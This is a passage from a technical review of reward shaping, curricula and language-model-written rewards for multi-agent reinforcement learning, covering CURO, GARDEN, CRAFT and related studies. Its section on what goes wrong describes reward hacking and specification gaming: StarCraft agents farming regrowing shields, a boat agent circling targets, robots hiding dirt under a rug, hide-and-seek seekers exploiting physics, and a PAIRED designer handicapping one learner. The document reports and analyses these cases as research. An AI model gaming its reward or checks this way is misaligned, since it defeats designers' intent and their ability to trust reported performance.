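where α_j is the weight of reward j, γ_j is its discount factor and r_j(t) is its value at step t. Players act every 0.05 seconds, so a goal ten seconds away is 200 steps in the future. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 13% of its value, and with γ = 0.999 for 82%. The agents can use a high factor for goals and a low one for the approach to the ball, which needs little planning. With a single discount factor, they would have to plan equally far ahead for both.

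The weight on moving towards the ball dropped quickly during training, and its discount factor shifted towards short-term returns. The discount factors for goals and for the ball's movement towards the goal shifted towards longer-term returns. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero at first and rose again near the end, a schedule few designers would have written, and the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

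Their behaviour changed along with the weights. At first, both players on a team ran for the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also tested a situation where one player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of that player, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. After 5 billion training steps, 100 trials produced 0 passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, they produced 76 and 56.

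Agents with the two extra rewards started winning against a player that moved at random much sooner than agents without them. Agents with separate discount factors also learned faster, reaching a given level against a fixed set of opponents after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion. They finished slightly worse against those opponents than agents with a single discount factor, but had the highest rating in a tournament among all the trained agents. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the training population was less varied than the fixed opponents.

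Those ablations don't include a version in which the extra rewards keep constant weights or follow a simple schedule down to zero while everything else evolves, so it is unclear how much the evolved weights contributed to passing. The agents also faced steadily better opponents, which is itself a curriculum and could have made ball chasing ineffective without any change in the weights. Match results only compare the agents with each other, so if all 32 share a bad habit, none of them loses because of it and selection doesn't remove it.

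### Making the target task more forgiving

A designer who can change the task's own rewards may not need a separate bonus. CURO, Shi and colleagues' method, changes them in tasks with strong relative overgeneralisation. In the predator hunt described earlier, a joint catch earns 10 points and a lone attempt loses the team 2. CURO adjusts these rewards to create easier source tasks that suit the agents' current ability, trains the agents on those, then moves them to the target task.

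With a penalty of c for a lone attempt, an attempt has a positive expected reward if the partner joins in with a probability above c/(10 + c). This threshold is 17% for the full penalty of 2, 9% for a penalty of 1 and 5% for a penalty of 0.5. If untrained partners join in 6% of the time, the designer can start with a penalty of 0.5. The predators then learn to attempt catches together, and as partners join in more often, the designer can raise the penalty to 1 and later to 2 for the same agents. If each catch needs three predators and the rewards stay the same, both partners must join in. When they act independently, each has to do so more than 41% of the time at the full penalty, so an easier starting task is even more important.

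Mathematically, this is annealing. Cutting the penalty from 2 to 0.5 gives the team the same reward as keeping it at 2 and adding a bonus of 1.5 for every lone attempt. The bonus shrinks to zero as the task becomes harder. Potential-based shaping couldn't provide such a bonus, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged once the agents' values are accurate. CURO has to change that ranking for a while because the original ranking keeps the predators apart.

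CURO carries its value function and replay buffer from each task to the next. Because the value function carries over, the agents start the harder task already expecting joint catches to be worth a lot. The replay buffer stores the past experience on which the algorithm trains, including examples of successful joint catches. Only the rewards differ between tasks, so the stored moves still lead to the same positions in the new task. But unless the program recalculates the stored rewards, old examples of lone attempts show too small a penalty until new experience replaces them.

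Shi and colleagues applied CURO to QMIX, which had failed in the hunt on its own. They report that CURO overcame severe relative overgeneralisation and significantly improved performance in several cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles. They also found that QPLEX, like WQMIX, still failed when the overgeneralisation was strong enough.

The source task needs a small penalty for attempting a catch alone, so that predators start learning to wait for a partner. Without one, a predator has no reason to check whether a partner is near. When the penalty returns, it has to learn to wait, and its first losses may push it back to avoiding catches altogether. CURO also requires the designer to know which part of the reward is holding the agents back, which is obvious in a predator hunt with one penalty but much less so in a game with dozens of rewards.

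*ReSCOM* (2025) also uses the reward as a curriculum, but for agents that learn to send each other messages. As training goes on, it shifts the reward from the main task towards communication. This order makes sense because a message can help only if its receiver knows how to act on it, so agents that can't yet do the task gain little from communicating. But annealing shifts the reward the other way, so that training ends on the task reward. If agents still earn a reward for communicating at the end of training, they may keep sending messages that don't help the team, so the designer has to check their performance on the task reward separately.

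## What goes wrong when rewards are shaped?

A shaped reward can rise while the task reward falls, because agents learn whatever behavior earns the most reward in training. This is a form of reward hacking, where agents earn a high reward as written but fail to do what the designer wanted. The cause may be the extra reward, but it can also be the task reward, the simulator or the choice of training partners, and the remedy depends on which it is.

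### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy, the reward that an agent trains on, with the true reward that the designer cares about. For a team with shaping, these are usually the shaped reward and the task reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

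J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point per room. A proxy that rewards only the attic gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the true ranking (1 against 2). A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

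A proxy reward that is safe for deterministic policies can become unsafe when policies may act randomly. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic, and the true reward also gives 1 for cleaning the kitchen. One policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first earns 0.6 under both rewards. The second earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every random policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

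Potential-based shaping passes this test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Most other bonuses fail it, but that doesn't mean they will cause trouble, since the definition also counts policies that training may never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive and proposes a threshold for the true reward instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting condition as

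J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

where π*_proxy is the best policy under the proxy and π_ref is a reference policy. The condition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. By this definition, a cook that spends the episode picking up a dish and putting it back is hacking its reward if the reference cook delivers even one soup. A cook that delivers three soups when it could have delivered four is not.

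Both definitions suggest checking the trained agents by scoring them on the task reward alone. This is easy when a simulator can count deliveries or wins, but it can't reveal a flaw in the task reward itself.

### Bonuses that agents can collect repeatedly

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports that soccer-playing agents given extra reward for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and keep touching it. This is the same failure as the dish loop. If parallel work earns a bonus, a team of language-model agents can do something similar by starting needless parallel subtasks.

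The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shield. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents let them recover and then attacked the shields again instead of destroying the units. The account comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the challenge, and appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, many of them directly from the researchers involved.

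Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and a 50-point shield, and agents earn 1 point of reward for each point of damage. They earn 150 for destroying it at once, but they can earn another 50 each time they let the shield regrow and strip it again, for as long as the battle lasts. If the designer instead rewards changes in a potential equal to minus the sum of the enemy's remaining health and shield, the agents lose 50 points when the shield regrows and earn them back when they strip it again, apart from a small discounting effect. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that don't have this form.

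A high score in training can hide such behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a single agent in a boat-racing game that scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the race. It circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Checking how often it finished would have exposed the problem.

Sometimes a small change to the bonus fixes the problem. Another agent, playing *Pokémon Red*, received a bonus whenever the screen looked different from those it had stored. It stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. The developer raised the amount of change needed for a bonus, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. In StarCraft, the researchers changed the reward to close the shield loophole, but the agents then found a way to break the simulator.

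### Averages that hide who loses

A group can also score well by sacrificing one of its members. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a learned policy set the acceleration of the automated ones. The true reward favoured short journeys and smooth driving. The proxy replaced journey time with average speed, a seemingly similar measure.

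Policies with small networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then moved faster, which raised average speed, but average journey time also rose because the stopped cars stayed on the ramp.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars travel at 20 m/s, and letting an eleventh merge slows all of them to 17 m/s. If the eleventh car stops instead, the average speed is higher, at 18.2 m/s. But if it waits five minutes before driving on at 20 m/s, the average journey over one kilometre takes 77 seconds, compared with 59 seconds if it merges. A team reward can hide a lazy agent in the same way, because the other agents' results make up for it.

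Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In five cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those the true reward dropped suddenly as the neural network grew. In the traffic-merging task, they classed seven of the 23 policies rewarded for average speed as problematic, and nine of the 16 rewarded for speed only near the merge. One of the researchers assigned these labels and left out ambiguous policies, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in general.

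In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. The exception was average speed in the merging task, which was negatively correlated with the true reward. A designer who tests a reward on a small network, or checks only that the two rewards usually rise together, could therefore miss the hacking.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward, by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a small trusted policy. For the average-speed proxy, their three detectors gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. It is safer to measure the true outcome and, for a team, to record each agent's outcome as well as the average.

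A reward based on the difference between two agents creates another way to benefit at someone else's expense. Dharna and colleagues describe such a case in PAIRED, an automatic curriculum with three learners. Two of them, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt the same task. The third designs the task and earns more the further the antagonist outperforms the protagonist. This reward is meant to produce tasks that are possible but that the protagonist can't yet do.

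When the researchers applied PAIRED to a simulated robot, the task designer could change the resistance of a joint during an episode. It appeared to distinguish between the two learners and applied stronger forces to the protagonist, which widened the margin between them without producing useful practice. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart, but the learners may have visited different positions. Making the designer choose the forces before the episode, and using the same forces for both learners, would prevent this.

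### Penalties that discourage useful work

Penalising each unwanted behaviour can make agents avoid useful actions too, while a penalty that is too small may have no effect. Ritz and colleagues measured both problems in their simulated factory, where each agent carries an item through a 5 × 5 grid of machines and has to complete four tasks. Most grid cells have room for only one agent. An agent earns 1 point for each completed task and loses 0.1 per step. The full set of penalties subtracts 0.2 for using a machine, 0.1 for leaving the marked paths, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for ignoring an emergency signal.

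Ritz and colleagues first trained four agents with one type of penalty at a time, which shows what each one does.

| Penalty | Effect on violations | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine use | A small penalty nearly eliminated use of the wrong machine | Tasks took longer, especially with larger penalties |
| Leaving the path | A small penalty nearly eliminated it | None |
| Collisions | Only a larger penalty was effective | Large penalties slowed learning |

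The machine penalty shows how avoidance can start. It applies to every use, so using the right machine earns 0.8 and using the wrong one loses 0.2. An agent that picks the right machine less than one time in five loses reward on average, even before the time penalty. Early in training it may learn to avoid machines, much as agents avoid the best action in the climbing game. Ritz and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suspect that some penalties interfere with exploration.

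With all the penalties except the emergency one, four agents committed far fewer violations and finished just as quickly. Eight agents also committed fewer violations, but they took longer with all three learning algorithms. Six agents that also had to freeze during emergencies learned to obey the signal but couldn't finish their work within the 50 steps allowed. With a different training schedule, agents could both obey the rules and finish the job.

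That schedule left out most of the penalties until the agents had had time to learn the job. In the emergency test, adding them halfway through training let the six agents finish their work with few violations. With eight agents and no emergencies, the result depended on the algorithm. Independent Q-learners finished almost as fast as they did without the extra penalties, and committed nearly as few violations as they did when every penalty applied from the start. VDN took almost as long as it did with every penalty from the start, and QMIX fell in between.

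This supports introducing penalties gradually, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the delay. Whenever the penalties changed, the program also raised the agents' exploration rate to 25% and reset part of the optimiser. Agents with fixed penalties should have received the same reset at the same time. The emergency test is particularly hard to interpret, because its reward terms should have cancelled over each episode.

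### Constraints instead of penalties

A penalty puts a price on each violation, and the designer has to guess a price that works. A constraint instead limits the total. The agents maximise their expected reward subject to

E[total cost] ≤ d

where the cost counts violations and d is the limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, as a penalty would, but adjusts λ during training. It raises λ while the agents exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below. The designer can then specify an acceptable number of collisions instead of working out how many deliveries a collision is worth. The limit still applies only on average, so a rule that agents must never break needs something stricter, such as blocking the forbidden action.

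Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a simplified version of this idea in a controlled demonstration where the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is known by design. A single robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that don't look dirty, up to 24, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

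Osei trained one agent on the proxy alone and a second on the proxy plus a penalty of 2 for hiding dirt or for still carrying it at the end of the episode. The table shows the results of each agent's final policy.

| | Proxy only | Proxy with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Patches hidden | 2 | 0 |

The proxy alone doesn't distinguish between these agents. Both also had potential-based shaping that guided them towards dirt and the bin, but this didn't prevent the hacking because such shaping leaves a proxy's flaws unchanged.

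Osei proves that, in this environment, the gain in proxy reward during an episode equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. Each patch that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, and the cost counts the last two. If the program could limit the cost to K, the number of deliveries would be at least the proxy gain minus K. This guarantee depends on the cost covering every way to cheat, which is easy in a small grid but hard in a real kitchen.

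The experiment didn't enforce such a limit. It kept λ fixed at 2, so the agent could still break the rules and take the penalty. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. The demonstrations therefore seem to have been essential, and the results don't show what the penalty achieves by itself.

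The reported totals also seem inconsistent. The second agent hid nothing but had a cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode with undelivered dirt, although Osei states that its policy was free of this behaviour. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a final proxy reward of 23 means a gain of 3. That matches the second agent's total, but Osei lists a gain of only 2 for the first. Osei used one layout and reports one final run of each agent, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence about how reliable the remedy is.

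Blocking forbidden actions can also leave a team deadlocked. Ritz and colleagues point out that if several agents need the same exit, blocking every move that would cause a collision keeps them apart but doesn't teach them to take turns. They can follow every rule and still get no work done, so the task reward still has to make coordination worthwhile.

### Faults in the simulator

Agents can also exploit a simulator even when the reward is simple and reasonable. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received any reward during the first 40% of the episode, when the seekers couldn't move, or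 any bonus for using objects.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter.

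This was possible because an agent could push itself in any direction even when it wasn't on the ground. If it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. The seekers really did find the hiders, so they hadn't found a loophole in the reward. That may be a welcome result in a study of how strategies emerge, but it would be useless for a team of robots, because no robot can move a box this way.

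Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction between flawed rewards and flawed environments. A flawed reward generally needs to be replaced, while a flawed environment needs a repair or an explicit rule. Baker and colleagues used such a rule, penalising agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Pan and colleagues report that, without this penalty, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. The penalty worked because it ruled out one behaviour that the hiders didn't need in order to play.

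Opponents may also learn to counter an exploit, but a designer can't rely on that. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building a shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' reward still fell after they discovered this defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

In competitive games, rewards depend on both teams, so a reward curve may not reveal when agents start exploiting a fault. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box riding appeared as only a slight increase in box movement, so the statistics are most useful as a prompt to watch recordings. If the agents are meant to control robots, a designer can also run them in a second simulator with different physics code. A strategy that depends on a fault in the first simulator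 should fail in the second.

### Habits that fail with unfamiliar partners

Two agents can score well together by adapting to each other's habits and then fail with other partners. The standard check is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of Overcooked agents that differed only in their random seeds, then compared their cross-play scores with their scores in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with.

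They also tested a remedy. At intervals during training, they paired agents from different runs, recorded the situations that arose and started later episodes from them. Each agent still learned only with its usual partner. The last two columns of the table give the results.

| | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
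| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The standard agents lost more than half their score with new partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, even though all the agents had trained in the same way. The varied starts recovered much of the loss, so many failures in these kitchens happened because a new partner led an agent into situations it had never seen, rather than because their plans were incompatible. A partner can cause such a failure just by moving slightly later than usual or leaving a plate on a different counter.

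Partners from different developers may also have trained on different shaped rewards. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studied this case in Overcooked. The shaping had six terms, each with a weight from 0 to 10. Three terms rewarded putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up soup, and the other three rewarded being near the dish dispenser, a pot or soup. A cook with a high weight on being near the pot might stay there and block a partner that relies on it to fetch a dish.

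Powell and colleagues tested whether training with several sets of weights prepares a cook for such partners. They used TrajeDi, which trains a population of varied agents and one more agent that learns to cooperate with all of them. They ran it ten times with different weights and combined the ten cooperating agents into one cook, which takes the action most of them choose. Its new partners had trained with MAPPO on random weights unknown to the cook.

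The table shows the average task reward in three kitchens. The "predicted best" weights come from a small network that was trained on 41 examples and then estimated the task reward for 1,000 random sets of weights. Evenly spread weights cover the whole range of each term.

| | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten agents, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
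| Ten agents, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten agents, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten agents, predicted best weights | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Much of the improvement came from combining ten agents, which more than tripled the reward in Random3 without changing the weights. Over that baseline, the two best methods raised the reward by a further 62% to 119%. This is good evidence that varying the shaping can help, but it's less clear that diversity is the reason. Random weights varied about as much as evenly spread ones and helped much less. The predicted best weights varied least but did about as well as the evenly spread ones, and most were close to the maximum, so stronger shaping may simply have produced better agents.

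HSP, whose training partners have hidden preferences, scored between 15 and 27 in the three kitchens, about the same as the single TrajeDi agent. Varied rewards therefore did little for HSP, although it did not benefit from ten agents voting. The new partners' weights also came from the same range as the training weights, which makes the test easier than one with partners that had a different kind of shaping.

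Powell and colleagues' main results don't include partners trained on the standard weights. Without them, there is no way to tell how much of the baseline's poor score is due to the different rewards and how much to meeting any new partner. Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that a new partner alone can lower scores substantially. A fuller test would pair every cook with partners from other runs on the same rewards, then with partners trained on different rewards, and score all the pairs only on deliveries.

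## Can language models write the rewards and the curricula?

Language models can write rewards and training tasks that produce better teams than a simulator's default settings do. But the evidence comes from only a handful of simulators, and few experiments compare the model's reward with one a person has tuned for the same task.

Systems that write rewards mostly follow a loop borrowed from Eureka, a method in which GPT-4 writes rewards for single robots:

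1. The designer gives the model a description of the task and often the simulator's source code.
2. The model writes a reward program, which takes in the state and the agents' actions and returns an extra reward for each agent.
3. An ordinary algorithm such as MAPPO trains agents on the task reward plus this extra reward.
4. The model receives the agents' scores and other statistics from training.
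5. The model revises the program, and the loop returns to step 3.

The finished agents run without the language model, so its speed doesn't limit theirs.

### A reward for each kitchen

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) ran this loop in four Overcooked kitchens. Each program first had to pass checks that it accepted the right inputs, returned one number per cook, gave the same output for the same input, kept its output within fixed bounds and handled missing data. If a program crashed, the model received the error message and had a limited number of attempts to fix the program.

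These checks catch broken code but not bad incentives. If the bound is 1 point per step and the extra reward has full weight, a cook that repeats a useless action could collect 200 points in a 200-step episode, as much as the task reward for ten soups. Urgun and Gungor therefore choose between programs by the task reward alone, so a program that teaches such a loop ranks below any program whose cooks deliver more soup.

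For each kitchen, the model wrote four programs, saw the results and wrote four more. MAPPO trained a new pair of cooks from scratch on each program, always with the same settings and for 21 training iterations. Besides the task reward, the model received three statistics:

- **Payoff imbalance** measures how unevenly the extra reward is split. If one cook collects 30 points of it and the other 10, the imbalance is 20/40, or 0.5.
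- **Incentive alignment** is the correlation between the two cooks' extra rewards from step to step.
- **Action coupling** measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's. It is 0 if they act independently and 1 if each action determines the other.

The table shows the task reward per episode, with 20 points for each soup.

| | Task reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
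|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest proportional gains were in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where the cooks get in each other's way or depend on handovers. Deliveries per episode rose from 1.6 to 5.15 in Forced Coordination and reached 7.65 in Coordination Ring. Urgun and Gungor list the Coordination Ring baseline as 0.15 deliveries, but this seems to be an error. The baseline's return of 13 implies 0.65 deliveries, which also fits their claim of a nearly twelvefold increase. The largest gain in points was in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can do most of the work alone.

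The baseline agents trained without any extra reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's programs are better than Overcooked's usual bonuses. In the CooT experiments, those bonuses alone raised the score in Coordination Ring from 5–10 points to about 40, so any sensible bonus might produce a large gain there. The experiment also compares the best of several training runs with a single baseline run, and the reported spread is across evaluation episodes, not repeated training runs.

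There is some evidence that the feedback helped. If the second round were no better than the first on average, its best program would have about a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first round's best in each kitchen, and about a 1 in 16 chance of doing so in all four. But the model saw earlier scores as well as the three statistics, and Urgun and Gungor didn't test a version without the statistics.

### One reward for several scenarios

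GARDEN, Urgun's follow-up, aims for a reward that also works in scenarios the language model has never seen. The model develops one reward program on three kitchens or three StarCraft-style battles. Agents then train from scratch with the unchanged program in two new scenarios of the same kind, so the test measures how well the reward transfers.

The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also has more freedom to investigate. It can read the simulator's code, write its own analyses of recorded episodes and test up to two drafts before submitting a program. In one kitchen, it found that the default-trained cooks never used the second pot. It wrote a reward that responded to demand and shared some of the credit for production. Deliveries in the recorded episodes rose from nine to twelve. In a battle of five marines against six, the team trained with its first draft won 22 of 256 test episodes. After looking at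 missed chances to fire, the model removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and changed several other terms. The team trained with the new draft won 238 of 256. Each of these results comes from one training run.

A fixed rule, rather than the model's own assessment, determines the final program. The rule uses the average improvement in task reward over the default across the development scenarios, measured as a percentage for kitchens and as a difference in win rate for battles. The table gives results in the new scenarios, averaged over ten training runs.

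| | Default reward | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination, % of default | 100 | 158 |
| Counter Circuit, % of default | 100 | 153 |
| 10 marines against 11, win rate | 27% | 96% |
| 10 random units against 10, win rate | 75% | 84% |

Here the default includes the built-in bonuses, which makes it a better baseline than the task reward alone. But Urgun kept both kinds of extra reward at constant weights, whereas JaxMARL's reference configuration for Overcooked fades the bonuses during training. The cooks therefore still earn full bonuses at the end of training, even for filling a pot too late to deliver the soup. Fading would have let the default-trained cooks concentrate on deliveries late in training.

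Constant weights are a fair way to compare two fixed rewards, but they don't show how much a JaxMARL user would gain by switching from the usual setup to GARDEN. The 58% and 53% improvements could overstate that gain. Urgun reports the kitchen scores only as percentages of the default, so readers can't compare them with results from annealed training elsewhere. This problem doesn't affect the battles, where the rise from 27% to 96% is the clearest evidence for a model-written reward.

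Urgun also tested two simpler ways of using the model in the battles. One gave it a standard report of training statistics, and the other refined the previous best program from component statistics, as Eureka does. Their average win rates were 84% and 79%, compared with 90% for GARDEN and 51% for the default. Most of the gain came from having a model write the reward. GARDEN's more elaborate investigation added 6 to 11 percentage points but used 155 model calls instead of 18, and over four times as much input text. Urgun ran each kind of search once, so a lucky search could account for some of the difference. One of the two new battles had also appeared in pilot experiments.

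### Curricula for traffic lights

A language model can also choose the next task. In *cMALC-D*, Satheesh, Powell and Wei (2025) tried this with traffic lights, each controlled by an agent. Each task has a context that describes the vehicles, including their length, top speed, acceleration and minimum gap. After the agents train on one context, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 uses the recent contexts and the agents' results to propose the next one.

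The model sometimes keeps proposing nearly the same traffic. After several similar proposals in a row, the program mixes the latest one with a random earlier context:

c_next = α · c_earlier + (1 − α) · c_proposed

With α = 0.5, a proposed top speed of 20 m/s and an earlier one of 10 m/s give 15 m/s.

Satheesh and colleagues argue that signals based on a critic, such as learning progress, are too noisy when several agents learn at once. They compared their method with three teachers that use such signals. PLR replays tasks with large critic errors, ACCEL makes small random changes to such tasks, and SPACE picks tasks on which the critic's value estimate is rising. The table shows the average reward on ten new contexts over five training runs.

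| | No curriculum | Random contexts | PLR | ACCEL | SPACE | cMALC-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, 1 × 3 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Hangzhou | 164.0 | 168.5 | 171.9 | 171.1 | 172.9 | 172.9 |
| Jinan, 3 × 4 | 115.8 | 112.4 | 112.0 | 110.3 | 114.5 | 116.6 |

The language model had a clear lead only in the smallest network. SPACE, which uses critic-based signals, matched it in Hangzhou, so such signals can work with many agents. In the larger Jinan network, the language model's lead over training without a curriculum was 0.8 points, less than the reported spread of either method.

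The ablation covers only the mixing step. Without it, performance in the larger Jinan network often declined as training went on, and mixing at random moments made training less stable. No version just changed the traffic a little at a time without the language model. ACCEL made small changes, but it also generated entirely new contexts and chose tasks by critic error. The language model's contexts changed more gradually than random ones, so gradual change alone might explain the advantage over random sampling.

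*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write both traffic scenarios and rewards for 16 intersections in Hangzhou. The model fills in numbers, such as the weights on delay and queue length, in tested templates to limit bad code. It also suggests a policy, and agents receive a penalty for departing from it, which fades to zero by the end of training.

A difficulty setting from 0.3 to 1 controls the scenarios. It drops by 0.1 when the average return over five episodes falls below 156.75. It rises by 0.05 when that average stays above 173.25 for two such windows, or when the difficulty hasn't changed for 15 episodes. Late in training, the average return was below 167 in every run, so by then high returns could rarely have raised the difficulty.

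Wu compared three versions, with four training runs each.

| | Return | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious curriculum, standard reward | 157.0 ± 3.1 | 711 ± 143 |
| Cautious curriculum, added reward and suggested policy | 158.9 ± 1.2 | 571 ± 141 |
| Freer curriculum, standard reward | 160.2 ± 4.7 | 602 ± 203 |

All three versions use a curriculum written by the language model, so none shows what the agents would achieve without one. The second version adds a reward and a suggested policy at once, so we can't tell which one helped. Wu's headline reductions in delay, of 20 to 28%, come from a single training run per version. Over all four runs they are 20% and 15%, and none of the differences in return is statistically significant. Wu puts more weight on the smaller spread of returns in the second version, but four runs are too few to rule out chance for that result either.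 The delays also don't fit the stated episode length of six minutes, so one of those figures must be wrong.

### Subtasks and rewards for robots

The curriculum and the reward matter together in *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), which trains pairs of robots in simulation. In the Gate task, two four-legged robots pass through a narrow opening without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot balances a seesaw while the other climbs it to a platform. In Lift, two robot arms pick up a pot and keep it level.

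A language model first writes several lists of subtasks and merges them into one. For the pot, the subtasks include approaching the handles, gripping them and starting to lift. The model then writes a reward for the first subtask, and MAPPO trains the robots on it. A vision-language model uses snapshots and recorded positions to judge whether the robots have succeeded. If not, it analyzes how each part of the reward changed during training and suggests how to revise the reward, up to three times per subtask.

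One such revision, the second for its subtask, corrected a reward for raising the pot 5 cm. The previous version rewarded lifting with 80 times the square of the height in meters and put a weight of 2 on keeping the pot level. At 5 cm, the lifting term was only 80 × 0.05² = 0.2, so the robots could get far more reward by leaving the pot level on the table. The revision changed the lifting term to 200 times the height, which is 10 at 5 cm, and halved the weight on balance, after which the robots lifted the pot.

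Each subtask starts with the policy from the previous one, but the program resets the critic because its predictions are based on the old reward. It also returns exploration to its original level so the robots don't stay stuck in their earlier behaviour.

Choi and colleagues removed each of the method's two parts separately. The table shows success rates for the best three of five attempts with each method.

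| | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| CRAFT's final reward, no curriculum | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Curriculum, no reward revision | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Reward revision, no curriculum (Eureka) | 83% | 15% | 41% |
| CRAFT | 78% | 59% | 95% |

In Gate, revising the reward was enough. The other two tasks have several stages that build on each other, and there the combination did much better than either part. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that a model-written curriculum helps beyond what a model-written reward achieves alone. Eureka had only nine training runs per search, to match CRAFT's budget, whereas its original version uses 80.

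Leaving out the two worst attempts hides how often the method fails. In Seesaw, two of CRAFT's five attempts never succeeded, so its average success rate over all five is about 36%. A designer who can train several teams in simulation and keep the best may accept that, but still has to spend compute on the teams that fail.

In a test of 35 final policies, the vision-language model recognised all 23 failures but rejected five of the 12 successes. Its mistakes therefore wasted training time but did not lead it to accept failed policies. Choi and colleagues found that the model relied more on the recorded positions than on the images. They also ran a Gate policy on two real robots without further training, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts.

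### Choosing tasks from video

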